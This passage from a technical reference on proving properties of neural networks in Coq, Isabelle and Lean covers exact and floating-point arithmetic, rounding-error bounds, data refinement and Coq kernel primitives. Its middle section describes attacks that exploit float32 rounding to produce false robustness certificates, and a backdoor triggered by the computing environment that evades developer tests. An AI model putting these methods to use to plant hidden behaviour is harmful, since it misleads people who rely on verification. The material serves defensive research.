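$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln 10^9}{2m}}$$

This gives 0.152 for the 2-bit network and 0.429 for the 16-bit network, so the more accurate network has the weaker bound from training data. On the test set, the term b ln 2 disappears and m is 40,000, so ε is 0.016 for both networks.

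A Python script wrote the trained weights into a Coq file, and Coq's extraction feature translated the network into a program in an ordinary programming language. A small unverified program then fed the images to the extracted network and printed the number of correct answers, and another Python script averaged the results. Coq proves the inequality between measured and true accuracy, but the measured value of 92.5% was computed outside Coq. Anyone who relies on the 77% bound therefore has to trust the extraction, the compiler and both scripts.

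The kernel could not have done the counting with these definitions. MLCert postulates floating-point numbers and their operations, so reduction would stop at the first multiplication. Quantising the weights to 2 bits reduces the number of possible networks but does not make evaluation easier, because MLCert converts the weights to a higher-precision format and rescales them before use.

A version with integer arithmetic could in principle do the counting inside Coq. One forward pass takes 7,940 multiply-accumulates, so running the test set would take about 318 million.

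### Exponentials and square roots

Many networks also use functions that lead out of the rational numbers. The exponential of any rational number except 0 is irrational. Softmax, which turns a list of outputs v into positive numbers that add up to 1, uses exponentials throughout:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(v)_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Normalisation layers divide by a standard deviation, which is a square root and usually irrational too.

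Softmax preserves the order of its inputs, so a user can omit it from the end of a classifier when only the winning class matters. This does not work inside an attention layer, where the network uses the values themselves.

Brucker and Stell define alternative versions of exp, sigmoid, softmax and several other functions in which a Taylor polynomial replaces the exponential:

$$T_n(x) = 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2!} + \cdots + \frac{x^n}{n!}$$

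These versions map rational numbers to rational numbers, but a low degree can change the answer. Suppose a network's two outputs are 1 and −4. Softmax gives about 0.993 and 0.007. With degree 2, T₂(1) is 2.5 and T₂(−4) is 5, so the Taylor version gives 1/3 and 2/3, which changes the predicted class. The polynomial T₂ falls until x = −1 and then rises, so it can change the order of the outputs if any of them is below −1. With degree 3, T₃(−4) is negative, and the results are no longer probabilities.

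A theorem about the Taylor version therefore applies to the original network only when combined with a bound on the error. For negative x, the error of Tₙ is at most |x|ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!. At x = −4, this bound first falls below one millionth at degree 19. High degrees also bring back the problem of long numbers, because the output of a polynomial of degree n is roughly n times as long as its input.

Interval arithmetic solves both problems. Its bounds always contain the true value, and the prover can keep the numbers short by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. If the outputs are 1 and 0, for instance, the first softmax value is e/(e + 1). Because e lies between 2.718 and 2.719, this value must lie between 0.7310 and 0.7312.

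If the bounds are too loose for the desired theorem, the prover can repeat the calculation with more precision. The Isabelle package has a proof method that tries 15, 30, 60 and then 120 bits. FloatLib uses a similar loop to round exponentials correctly in posit arithmetic, an alternative to the usual floating-point formats. It has to decide whether eˣ lies above or below a rational threshold, so it tightens the bounds until the threshold falls outside them. George and colleagues prove that this eventually happens for every nonzero rational x, because eˣ is irrational and cannot equal the threshold. Their optional exponential for ordinary binary formats has a weaker guarantee. The proof shows that the fast code matches the library's own approximation, but not that the result is the correctly rounded exponential.

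Square roots are easier because the kernel can check them by squaring. For non-negative numbers, t ≤ √a exactly when t² ≤ a. Since 1.414² is 1.999396 and 1.415² is 2.002225, √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. The two bounds are a certificate that the kernel can check with two multiplications and two comparisons. Extending the number type to include the root, as with p + q√2, is less practical for normalisation because each new input usually produces a different root.

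Bounds for exponentials can come from verified code or from external software. George and colleagues cite work by Faissole, Geneau de Lamarlière and Melquiond, who verified a fast exponential for CoqInterval, a Coq library that proves numerical bounds. Their proof covers the exponential's lookup tables and bit manipulations. *TorchLean* can instead take bounds from external software such as the Arb library. Unless Lean checks those bounds independently, the external software becomes part of the trusted base.

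For a quantised network, a lookup table may be enough. An 8-bit code has only 256 values, so a table for exp needs 256 entries, and a user can prove each one correct using intervals. FloatLib also uses tables for 8-bit operations with two inputs. Each table has 65,536 entries and a proof that every entry matches the exact reference. A table for three inputs would need 16.8 million entries, so the library calculates those operations exactly instead.

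## The gap between a float32 network and its exact model

Even a kernel-checked theorem about an exact model can be false of the network that runs. A network with one hidden neuron is enough to show this:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{24}), \qquad y = h - 2^{24}$$

In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every x ≥ 0, so a kernel can prove that the output is positive whenever the input is at least ½. In float32, the numbers between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ are all even. At x = 1, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2²⁴, so the output is 0. Every other input between ½ and 1 also gives 0. At the next float32 number above 1, the sum rounds up and the output is 2.

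Few networks used in practice contain such large constants, but many proofs about networks ignore rounding in the same way. For example, *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) points out that VerSAILLE, a method for proving that a neural-network controller stays safe indefinitely, assumes a real-valued network.

### Sources of the difference

The weights can change before any computation starts, because the Isabelle importer rounds them to decimals. In the compass network, it turns a weight of about 0.041088365018 into 0.041088365. The error is only about 1/200 of the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers, but the theorem is about a slightly different network. *TorchLean* points out that converting between file formats can also change the meaning of an operation.

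Each arithmetic operation then adds an error of its own. The standard model of floating-point arithmetic is

$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u$$

where ∘ is one of the basic operations, fl(a ∘ b) is its computed result, and u is 2⁻²⁴ for float32, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The model does not apply to results that overflow, and results extremely close to zero need a small absolute error term as well.

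Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions. In float32, (2²⁴ + 1) + 1 is 2²⁴, but 2²⁴ + (1 + 1) is 2²⁴ + 2. A processor splits a long sum among many parallel units, and the split depends on the hardware and the library.

Fused operations also change the arithmetic. A fused multiply-add computes ab + c with one rounding instead of two. Winograd convolution replaces the original products with fewer products of transformed numbers, which is faster but less accurate.

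Many networks run in lower precision than float32. The float16 format has 11 significant bits, so its unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹, and bfloat16 has 8, so its u is 2⁻⁸.

The IEEE floating-point standard requires correct rounding for basic arithmetic and square roots but only recommends it for functions such as exp, so the last bits of an exponential can change with the library version. In *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (2025), Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues allow for this with a relative error of up to ℓu for each activation function, where u is the unit roundoff and ℓ depends on the software. In their set-up, ℓ was 2 for tanh.

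One set of weights can therefore produce many float32 functions. A theorem about the deployed network has to specify one of them or cover them all.

### Agreement on stored inputs

Brucker and Stell allow a tolerance when they compare the compass network's outputs in Isabelle with TensorFlow's saved predictions, because Isabelle's real numbers are exact and TensorFlow's are 32-bit floats. For two versions of the network, the tolerance is 0.001 on each of four stored inputs.

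These lemmas are good evidence that the import worked, but a small error in a weight could still pass. No second-layer weight printed in the package's manual is larger than about 2.4, so an error of 0.0003 in a first-layer weight changes each output by at most about 0.0007. Another lemma checks the whole imported test file with a tolerance of 0.000001, so it would catch most errors of that size.

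None of this limits the difference on any other input. A user could check all 512 black-and-white 3 × 3 pictures, but there are far too many greyscale ones to check. The saved predictions also come from one run of TensorFlow, and a different processor or library version might give slightly different ones.

### Counterexamples to verified robustness

Most research on this gap concerns robustness, the property that no small change to an input changes the predicted class. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked the verifier MIPVerify. For each image, MIPVerify is supposed either to prove robustness or to find a change that breaks it. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and allowed changes of up to 0.1 and 2/255 per pixel. Their attack had three steps:

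1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify still declared it robust but would have rejected it after further darkening by less than 10⁻⁷ of the original brightness.
2. MIPVerify then searched the permitted changes for the image with almost the smallest margin, meaning the gap between the correct class's output and the highest other output.
3. They made random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image and kept those that reduced the margin, until the network gave a different answer or 1,000 rounds had passed.

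They tried this on 32 images from each data set with five PyTorch implementations of convolution, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. These included 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd implementation and 50 of the 256 that used the other four.

The darkened images were deliberately made to be as close as possible to the limit of robustness, so these rates do not apply to ordinary images. MIPVerify's solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so its own rounding may have caused some of the false claims.

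A proof assistant can eliminate rounding in the verifier by using exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this is enough when the network itself runs in floating point. He used a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes with exact fractions. For each competing class, the certifier has a constant L such that moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin, the predicted class's lead over that class, by at most Lε. It certifies an input if every margin is larger than the corresponding Lε. L is usually an overestimate, which might have left enough room for the network's rounding errors.

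Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three float32 networks and then stopped searching. These certificates were for distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below the networks' standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. At the standard distances, an attack on every certified test image found no counterexample.

Murray then altered the weights in the same way as in the example with 2²⁴. The new MNIST network adds 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer, and the output biases subtract the effect. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 10⁶ are 1/16 apart, so rounding loses much of the signal. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, because biases do not affect L. For 24 of them, Murray found a picture within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false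 certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter much for an honestly trained float32 network with a comfortable margin, but it matters a great deal if the weights come from someone untrusted. Murray also describes an attack by Szász and colleagues in which the hidden trigger is the computing environment rather than the input. The network detects the order of summation or the precision and changes its behaviour, so tests on the developer's machine may not reveal the attack. All the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested were vulnerable.

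### Adding a rounding bound to the margin

A sound proof needs a separate bound on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that merely verifying a slightly larger distance than necessary guarantees nothing. In the example with 2²⁴, the output jumps from 0 to 2 between neighbouring inputs, so no reasonable constant L can describe the jump.

The usual bound starts with a dot product of length n. Each product goes through one rounding when the computer forms it and at most n − 1 more during the additions. The computed result is therefore

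$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k x_k (1 + \theta_k), \qquad |\theta_k| \le \gamma_n = \frac{nu}{1 - nu}$$

provided that nu is less than 1. The error is at most γₙ times the sum of the absolute values |wₖxₖ|, whatever the order of the additions.

Now take a whole ReLU layer. Let x̂ₖ be its computed inputs, and suppose each differs from the exact value by at most eₖ. Adding the bias b takes one more rounding, so the error of output i is at most

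$$\sum_k |w_{ik}|\, e_k \;+\; \gamma_{n+1}\Big(\sum_k |w_{ik}|\,|\hat x_k| + |b_i|\Big)$$

The left-hand sum is the error inherited from earlier layers, and the rest is the error this layer introduces. ReLU does not round, and it never increases the difference between two numbers. The bound for one layer gives the eₖ for the next.

For the compass network, this calculation shows that with the manual's weights and any float32 pixel values between 0 and 1, the two layers together cause an error of less than 0.00002 in each output. The test on stored inputs cannot establish this bound. The north-west arrow's two highest outputs are about 1.98 apart, so every float32 implementation that rounds each operation normally will choose the same class for it, regardless of the order of addition. Proving the bound takes about as much arithmetic as a few forward passes.

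Murray uses a similar bound, with vector and matrix norms in place of individual entries, to repair the robustness certificate. Let m̂ be the margin that the float32 network computes for the original input. Let E₀ be a bound on the rounding error in that margin and E₁ a bound that holds for every input within distance ε. The new certificate requires

$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - E_0 - E_1 > 0$$

for every competing class. Subtracting E₀ gives a lower bound on the exact margin at the original input. Subtracting Lε extends this to every nearby input, and subtracting E₁ accounts for rounding there. A prover that computes the exact margin can start from it and omit E₀. The method also checks that no operation can overflow.

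The new certifier rejects every false certificate that Murray found. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that it certifies. For the last column, the certifier uses an additional float64 run of the network to tighten the bounds.

| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding bound | Bound with float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
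| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

Most of these networks lose little. The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the permitted change. A network with the same architecture loses only about one percentage point on the 62-class EMNIST task.

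Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The experiments also did not use TensorFlow's float32 code, which replaces the tiniest nonzero results with zero. An extension of the theory covers this behaviour, but Murray has not checked it in Rocq. The theory does not cover fused operations.

### Wide sums and low precision

For a sum of 4,096 products in float32, nu is 2⁻¹² and γₙ is about 0.00024, so the error is at most about 0.024% of the sum of the products' absolute values. The error can still be large compared with the result if positive and negative products nearly cancel.

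If the running total is in bfloat16, nu is 16 and the formula for γₙ no longer applies. A more careful version, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, is still valid but gives about 8.6 million, which is too large to be useful. Sums in this format can in fact be badly wrong. Adding 4,096 ones one at a time gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256.

Accelerators often multiply low-precision numbers but keep the running total in float32. The product of two bfloat16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, so float32 normally holds it exactly, and the much smaller float32 error bound applies to the sum. Storing the layer's output in bfloat16 then adds a relative error of up to 1/256.

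### Why the bounds become loose in deep networks

The inherited error grows at every layer. Suppose each layer has 4,096 inputs and random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64, a typical scale for that width. The absolute values of one neuron's weights then add up to about 51. If the activations are at most 1, the error bound is about 0.012 after one layer, 0.65 after two and 33 after three, which is far larger than the activations.

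Bounds based on matrix norms grow more slowly, but for these random matrices they still roughly double at each layer. Murray's networks have five to twelve hidden layers and were trained to keep L small, so ordinary networks would probably have a larger L.

The way a verifier accounts for rounding also affects how many results it keeps. GPUPoly, another verifier, adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis. In Murray's comparison, which undercounted GPUPoly's float32 rounding errors, GPUPoly kept 99.6% of its correct, verified results on MNIST but only 1.3% to 70% on four other networks. Murray's certifier with the float64 run kept at least 98.3% on four of the five networks and 76.6% on CIFAR-10.

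Worst-case bounds are pessimistic because they cover the case where all the errors reinforce each other, but in practice many cancel. Beuzeville and colleagues prove both worst-case and probabilistic results. Their main worst-case theorem shows that the computed output equals the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. In a ReLU layer with n inputs, each weight changes by at most a fraction γₙ of its size. The changes depend on the input, so different inputs may need different networks.

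A prover could use this theorem by treating each weight as an interval. If a property holds for every network whose weights are within 0.025% of the trained ones, it also holds for the float32 network with 4,096 inputs per layer, barring overflow and underflow. But interval bounds on this family also grow with depth.

The probabilistic theorems replace n with λ√n. For one rounding product, the bound holds with probability at least

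$$1 - 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

λ must be about 6.6 for the bound to hold across a whole 4,096 × 4,096 layer with 99% probability, which makes the bound roughly a tenth of the worst case. The experiments use λ = 1, where the formula gives a negative probability, so those curves are useful estimates but not guarantees.

If the weights and inputs also behave like independent random numbers and the weights have mean zero, the bound for the dot products no longer depends on n. On networks trained on Fashion MNIST, this bound came closest to the measured errors.

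These results explain why large networks often work well in low precision, but they assume that each rounding error has an average of zero, whatever the earlier errors were. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random, guarantees this. With ordinary rounding, the errors can all have the same sign, as they do in the sum of 4,096 ones. A kernel could check a proof of the probabilistic theorem, but the theorem would not establish what a particular network does on a particular input.

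Quantisation can avoid the problem. Jia and Rinard suggest making every activation a multiple of one number, s₀, and every weight a multiple of another, s₁. Each exact dot product is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of summation. With whole-number codes between −127 and 127, every partial sum of up to 1,040 products stays below 2²⁴ in magnitude, so float32 can add them in any order without rounding. The image network has 784 inputs, which is within this limit.

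## Replacing proof-friendly matrices with efficient ones

Most of the work in a forward pass is multiplying weight matrices by activation vectors. The definition of a matrix that makes proofs easiest is usually inefficient to compute with. Data refinement lets a user write proofs about one representation and compute with another, using a theorem that the two give the same results.

### Why index functions are slow

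Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, defines a matrix as a function that takes a row index and a column index and returns an entry. This makes many proofs short. The transpose of A sends (i, j) to A(j, i), and two matrices are equal when they agree at every pair of indices. *TorchLean* defines its tensors in the same style.

A function does not store its values, so a program may compute the same entry many times. In the image network, each of the 10 outputs reads all 128 hidden values. If the network represents the hidden layer as a function and the evaluator does not cache results, each read recomputes a sum of 784 products, and one forward pass takes about 1,005,000 multiply-accumulates instead of 101,632. The graph model in Isabelle repeats work for the same reason.

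Trained weights follow no formula, so a function that returns them has to look them up in a table. In Coq's SSReflect library, a matrix is a function backed by a flat list of its entries. Dénès, Mörtberg and Siles (2012) point out in *A refinement-based approach to computational algebra in Coq* that every read has to traverse this list. The library also locks some definitions against reduction to keep type checking fast, so Coq cannot evaluate even the sum of two explicit polynomials.

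These costs can make a calculation impossible in practice. *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) describes a Coq program for a problem about high-dimensional polytopes. The first version used unary natural numbers, fractions stored with proofs that they were in lowest terms, and SSReflect-style matrices. It did not finish in a reasonable time even on the simplest instances, so a later version used simpler data types.

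### Relating two representations

A refinement starts with a relation R between abstract values, which suit proofs, and concrete values, which suit computation. For a vector x of length n, let R(x, l) mean that the list l has n entries and that entry j is x(j).

The user then proves a lemma for each operation, which says that related inputs give related outputs. For addition, with ⊕ as the function that adds two lists entry by entry, the lemma is

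$$R(x, k) \text{ and } R(y, l) \;\Longrightarrow\; R(x + y,\; k \oplus l)$$

A transfer theorem extends this to whole programs. If a program P uses only operations that have such lemmas, then R(x, l) implies that the abstract result P(x) is related to the concrete result P′(l). The kernel can therefore compute P′(l), and the user gets a theorem about P(x).

The relation does not have to be one-to-one. If it links a fraction to every pair of integers (m, e) for which the fraction equals m × 2ᵉ, then 5/4 is related to both (5, −2) and (10, −3). Multiplying such pairs preserves the relation, so nobody has to choose a standard pair for each fraction.

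### A matrix-vector product in three forms

The first layer of the two-input network from the start of this reference has the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -1 \\ 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Take the input x = (1, 1) and count rows and columns from zero.

1. As index functions, the product is (Wx)(i) = Σⱼ W(i, j) · x(j).
2. As a list of rows, W is [[½, −1], [1, ½]] and x is [1, 1]. A recursive function "dot" multiplies the first entries of two lists and adds the result to the dot product of the remaining entries. For empty lists it returns 0. Applying it to each row gives [−½, 3/2].
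3. As an array of arrays, W has the same entries in the same order, and a loop replaces the recursion.

Induction on the length of a row connects the first two forms. If the row is empty, both sums are 0. Otherwise, the first products agree because the first entries do, and the sums of the remaining products agree by the induction hypothesis. Applying this to every row shows that Wx is related to the list the program computes.

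A second relation connects the list program to the array program by relating lists to arrays with the same entries. The two relations compose, so an index function is related to an array whenever some list is related to both. Adding the biases and applying ReLU are entrywise operations that need only short lemmas. With those lemmas, the transfer extends to the whole layer and then to the whole network. The proof that (Wx)(1) = 3/2 uses the transfer theorem to replace the left-hand side with an entry of the computed list, and the kernel then reduces that entry.

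The choice of representation hardly matters for a 2 × 2 matrix. The next table counts the steps for the 128 × 784 weight matrix in the first layer of the image network. One step means moving one place along a list or looking up one array position.

| Representation | Steps to read entry (i, j) | Average | Steps to read all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function over a flat list | 784i + j | about 50,000 | about 5 billion |
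| List of rows, read by index | i + j | 455 | about 46 million |
| List of rows, read in order | 1 from the previous entry | 1 | about 100,000 |
| Array of arrays | 2 | 2 | about 200,000 |

Most of the gain comes from reading a list in order, which suits a dense layer because the layer uses each row from beginning to end. Arrays are better for programs that jump between distant entries, but they require support from the prover. Coq's kernel has them built in. In a prover without arrays, a user can store the entries in a balanced tree, which takes about 17 steps per read for a matrix of this size.

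### The Coq Effective Algebra Library

Dénès, Mörtberg and Siles built this kind of refinement into CoqEAL, the Coq Effective Algebra Library. A function translates each abstract matrix into a list of rows, and a proof shows that different matrices have different translations. For each operation, a "morphism lemma" states that translating the result gives the same list as applying the list version of the operation to the translated inputs.

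Dénès and colleagues kept the change of matrix representation separate from changes to the algorithm. Winograd's version of Strassen's method, which is unrelated to Winograd convolution, cuts each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block products instead of eight, but needs 15 additions and subtractions. They first proved it correct for abstract matrices, in a two-line proof that uses Coq's `ring` tactic for one step. They then used the morphism lemmas to move the algorithm to lists.

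Their benchmarks squared integer matrices and polynomials with `vm_compute`, Coq's bytecode evaluator. Winograd's algorithm was faster than ordinary matrix multiplication, and Karatsuba's was faster than ordinary polynomial multiplication. The graphs extend to matrices of about 200 × 200, with times up to around 100 seconds, and to polynomials of about degree 1,000, with times up to around 30 seconds. If those longest times are for the ordinary algorithms at the largest sizes, Coq performed roughly 30,000 to 80,000 multiply-accumulates per second.

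At that speed, one forward pass of the image network would take one to three seconds, and 10,000 test images would take three to nine hours. These estimates are rough because the computers date from 2012 and a network's exact fractions are longer than small integers. The benchmarks compare only algorithms that run on lists or other simple types, so they do not measure the gain from replacing abstract matrices.

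Winograd's algorithm would not speed up a single forward pass, where each layer multiplies a matrix by one vector. It could help with a test set, because a user can combine many inputs as the columns of a second matrix.

In the first version of CoqEAL, users had to write each algorithm twice, once for each representation, and the morphism lemmas allowed no variation in how a result was written. For example, ¼ + ¼ is ½, which translates to the pair (1, 2), but adding (1, 4) to itself without cancelling gives (8, 16). The lemma fails even though both results represent the same fraction.

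Cohen, Dénès and Mörtberg (2013) solved both problems in *Refinements for free!* by replacing the translation with a relation and writing each algorithm once for an unspecified number or matrix type. The relation lets both (1, 2) and (8, 16) represent 1/2. Each algorithm takes its operations, such as addition and multiplication, as arguments, so a user can prove it correct for the abstract type and then substitute the concrete type.

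The substitution is safe because of parametricity, a property of programs that work for any type. Such a program can handle its data only through the operations that it receives. Consider a neuron

$$\mathrm{neuron}(w, v, b, x, y) = \max(wx + vy + b,\; 0)$$

If the concrete multiplication, addition and maximum all preserve R, and the two zeros are related, then the two products, their sum and the output are related too. The proof follows the structure of the formula, so a program can construct it. In the 2013 framework, Coq's type class search constructs the proof from a database of lemmas, and the kernel checks it.

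The search handled programs that work for any type, but not types that depend on values. Users also had to prove some basic lemmas by hand, such as those for pairs. The generic algorithms pass matrix sizes to operations that may not need them, but Cohen, Dénès and Mörtberg report that preliminary benchmarks suggested this does not slow the algorithms down much.

A valid refinement can still be a bad choice for a neural network. The library's example refinement for fractions never reduces them to lowest terms, so a neuron with 784 inputs would produce the enormous denominators described earlier. The pairs (m, e) would suit float32 weights better, and the same kind of transfer theorem would apply to them.

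### Statements with quantifiers

CoqEAL can transfer a calculation such as net(1, 1) = 3/2, but not a statement that begins "for every input", as robustness claims do. To prove such a claim using concrete inputs, a user needs to know that every abstract input has a concrete counterpart. Otherwise the concrete statement might leave some inputs out.

*Trocq* (Cohen, Crance and Mahboubi, 2023) extends transfer to such statements and to types that depend on values, such as vectors whose type includes their length. Its Coq tactic translates the current goal into the other representation and proves that the new goal implies the old one. The user registers the relations between types and operations in advance.

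Trocq also tracks how much information each transfer requires. A relation has six levels of information in each direction, from nothing beyond the relation itself to everything required for a full equivalence. Some earlier methods always required a full equivalence and relied on the univalence axiom, which makes equivalent types interchangeable. Trocq avoids this axiom where possible. Coq has no reduction rule for it, so a calculation that reaches it can get stuck.

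One example starts with the fact that the first entry of a constant vector is that constant, stated for Coq's standard vectors. Trocq transfers this fact to vectors built from nested pairs and, in the same step, replaces integers with integers modulo p. Only the vector types are equivalent. For the number types, it is enough that converting a number modulo p to an integer and back returns the same number.

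The Trocq plugin consists of about 3,000 lines of Coq proofs and 1,200 lines of metaprogramming. Its developers describe it as a prototype that needs a better user interface. A translation can also get stuck if the user has registered a lemma at the wrong level. For example, lists need several versions of essentially the same lemma. The examples involve algebra, bit vectors and infinite sums, so it is unclear how well Trocq would handle the weights of a real network.

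### Lists and matrices in Isabelle

Brucker and Stell apply the idea to neural networks. To prove that their list and matrix models agree, they define conversions in both directions. Converting a well-formed network to the other model and back returns the original network.

Their main equivalence theorem states that a network in the list model gives the same prediction as its conversion in the matrix model. It has two conditions:

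- The layers must have consistent sizes for the given input. If a row had too few weights, the list model could ignore the surplus inputs while the matrix had entries without a defined value.
- Every activation function must return as many numbers as it receives.

The proof treats each kind of layer separately and then uses induction over the list of layers. The hardest case, the dense layer, is essentially the matrix-vector example above. A second theorem covers conversion in the other direction.

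The package's examples do not use this equivalence. They import each network separately for each model and prove similar lemmas again. For the line classifier, a user could instead transfer the formula from the list version, whose proof does not call an oracle. The user would then have to check the two conditions and show that the converted network equals the imported one, which is a small calculation for 131 parameters.

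Isabelle can also refine data during code generation. *Data Refinement in Isabelle/HOL*, by Haftmann, Krauss and colleagues, describes how the code generator supplies efficient code for abstract types such as sets and numbers, so that tools like `eval` can compute with them. Thiemann and Yamada's *Theory Matrix_IArray_Impl* does this for the matrix type that Brucker and Stell use. It implements matrices as arrays of arrays and proves an equation for each operation. The code generator then uses these equations in place of the original definitions.

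The proofs guarantee correct results but not speed. In the logic, Isabelle's immutable array is a list in a wrapper, so reading entry j means walking along that list. Reads take constant time only after the code generator has translated the type into a real array in the target language. `eval` therefore benefits from this refinement, but `code_simp` still walks along the lists. For matrix multiplication, Thiemann and Yamada turn the rows and columns back into lists before computing the dot products, which only need the entries in order.

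### Materialization in TorchLean

TorchLean's index functions cause a further problem during training. Each step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from every weight:

$$W_{t+1}(i, j) = W_t(i, j) - \eta\, G_t(i, j)$$

where G is the gradient and η the learning rate. If the new tensor is a function, it holds a reference to the old one, which refers to the one before. Programmers call a function with such stored references a closure. After 1,000 steps, reading a single weight runs through a chain of 1,000 closures.

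TorchLean addresses this with an operation called materialization, which evaluates every entry once and rebuilds the tensor from an array of the results. The new tensor returns the same value as the old one at every index, so the two are equal as functions, and theorems about the old tensor also apply to the new one. Materializing the activations after each layer would also prevent the repeated computation described at the start of this section.

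As in Isabelle, the full speed-up in Lean requires compiled code. Lean's kernel treats an array as a structure that contains a list, so array reads during reduction do not take constant time.

### Costs that remain

Refinement adds nothing to the trusted base when the kernel checks every lemma, but this checking takes computation. The lemmas about operations take the same amount whatever the size of the matrix. Showing that a particular list represents a particular matrix may take much more. If a user imports the matrix and the list separately, the kernel must compare every entry. The user can avoid this by importing only the list and defining the matrix as the function that reads from it. The kernel then only has to check that the rows have the right lengths.

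Every weight also has to enter the prover as part of a term, and the kernel has to type-check that term before computing with it. A forward pass then reads each weight at least once, except those it can skip because the activation is zero. For the image network, this means about 100,000 reads and as many multiplications, whatever data structure is used.

Floating-point rounding limits which refinements are valid. Winograd's algorithm and Brucker and Stell's equivalence theorem both rely on the laws of a ring, which float32 addition breaks because a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. A refinement for a float32 network can change how the program stores its numbers, but it has to keep every operation in the same order or include a bound on the difference in results.

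## Machine integers, floats and arrays in the Coq kernel

Data refinement gives the kernel a better program to run, but speed also depends on how the kernel stores numbers. Coq's natural numbers date from 1989 and are unary. Binary integers followed in 1994 and trees of 31-bit machine words in 2006, according to the timeline in *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq* (Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and colleagues, 2023). The kernel now also has primitive types that use the computer's own formats, including 63-bit integers, arrays and 64-bit floating-point numbers. The kernel runs OCaml or C code for their operations, which have no definition inside the logic, and axioms describe the results.

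### The bytecode machine behind `vm_compute`

Coq's ordinary reduction machine works on terms directly. The `vm_compute` tactic compiles a term to bytecode, runs it on a virtual machine and converts the result back into a term. Armand, Grégoire and colleagues (2010) describe this machine in *Extending Coq with Imperative Features and its Application to SAT Verification*. It has an environment with the values of the variables, a pointer to the current instruction, and a stack. To apply a function to an argument, it takes these steps:

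1. It pushes the place to return to onto the stack.
2. It evaluates the argument and pushes the value.
3. It evaluates the function, which gives a closure (a pointer to the function's code together with a saved environment).
4. It jumps to that code, which moves the argument from the stack into the environment.
5. At the end of the code, it returns to the saved place with the result on the stack.

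A case distinction is a jump that depends on a numeric tag stored with each constructor.

A kernel must also evaluate terms that contain unknowns, such as net(x, 1). The machine represents an unknown by a block called an accumulator, which stores the arguments it is applied to. Accumulators have the same layout as closures, so the machine needs no extra test when it applies a function. If the final result is a function, Coq applies it to a fresh unknown and runs the machine again on the body.

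Programs on this virtual machine run about as fast as OCaml bytecode, which Armand and colleagues put at 5 to 10 times slower than OCaml machine code. Any proof that uses `vm_compute` adds the bytecode compiler and the virtual machine to the trusted base. Coq's separate checker, coqchk, contains neither, according to the Coq developers' bug list (Debian's copy of *critical-bugs.md*). Coqchk is therefore a partly independent check, but only of calculations small enough for ordinary reduction.

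### 63-bit integers

Armand and colleagues first added machine integers without changing the logic. They defined an integer as an ordinary data type with one constructor that holds n bits, and defined addition through Coq's unbounded integers. Only the virtual machine treated such a value as a machine word. Its addition instruction used machine addition if both arguments were machine words, and the definition otherwise.

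This design relied on an unstated assumption that the processor's addition matched the definition. The compact integers also existed only while the virtual machine was running, so a large certificate stored in a proof took up far more space. *Towards primitive data types for COQ* (Dénès, 2013) proposed making integers and arrays primitive types instead, and Coq 8.10 introduced primitive integers. They have 63 bits because OCaml uses one bit of each 64-bit word to distinguish integers from pointers.

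The interface has the usual arithmetic, comparisons, shifts and logical operations, and every evaluator can compute with them. The assumptions are now explicit axioms. If φ(x) is the mathematical integer that x represents, the axiom for addition is

$$\varphi(x + y) = (\varphi(x) + \varphi(y)) \bmod 2^{63}$$

Each operation on primitive integers takes constant time. These operations are all the arithmetic a dense layer needs in a network with 8-bit codes, because the layer's sums easily fit in 63 bits. The integers are unsigned, but addition and multiplication modulo 2⁶³ also work for negative codes in two's complement. Comparison and division need signed versions.

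### Persistent arrays

An ordinary array lets a program overwrite an entry, but in Coq's logic a value never changes. Writing to an array must therefore produce a new array and leave the old one intact. Copying every entry on each write would be slow.

Coq's persistent arrays avoid copying the array on each update. Suppose a is the array [5, 7, 9], and a program defines b by setting position 1 of a to 8. The implementation overwrites the stored 7, and b uses this storage. It then replaces a with a note that a is the same as b, except that position 1 holds 7. If the program next defines c by setting position 2 of b to 0, c uses the storage, and b becomes a note that refers to c.

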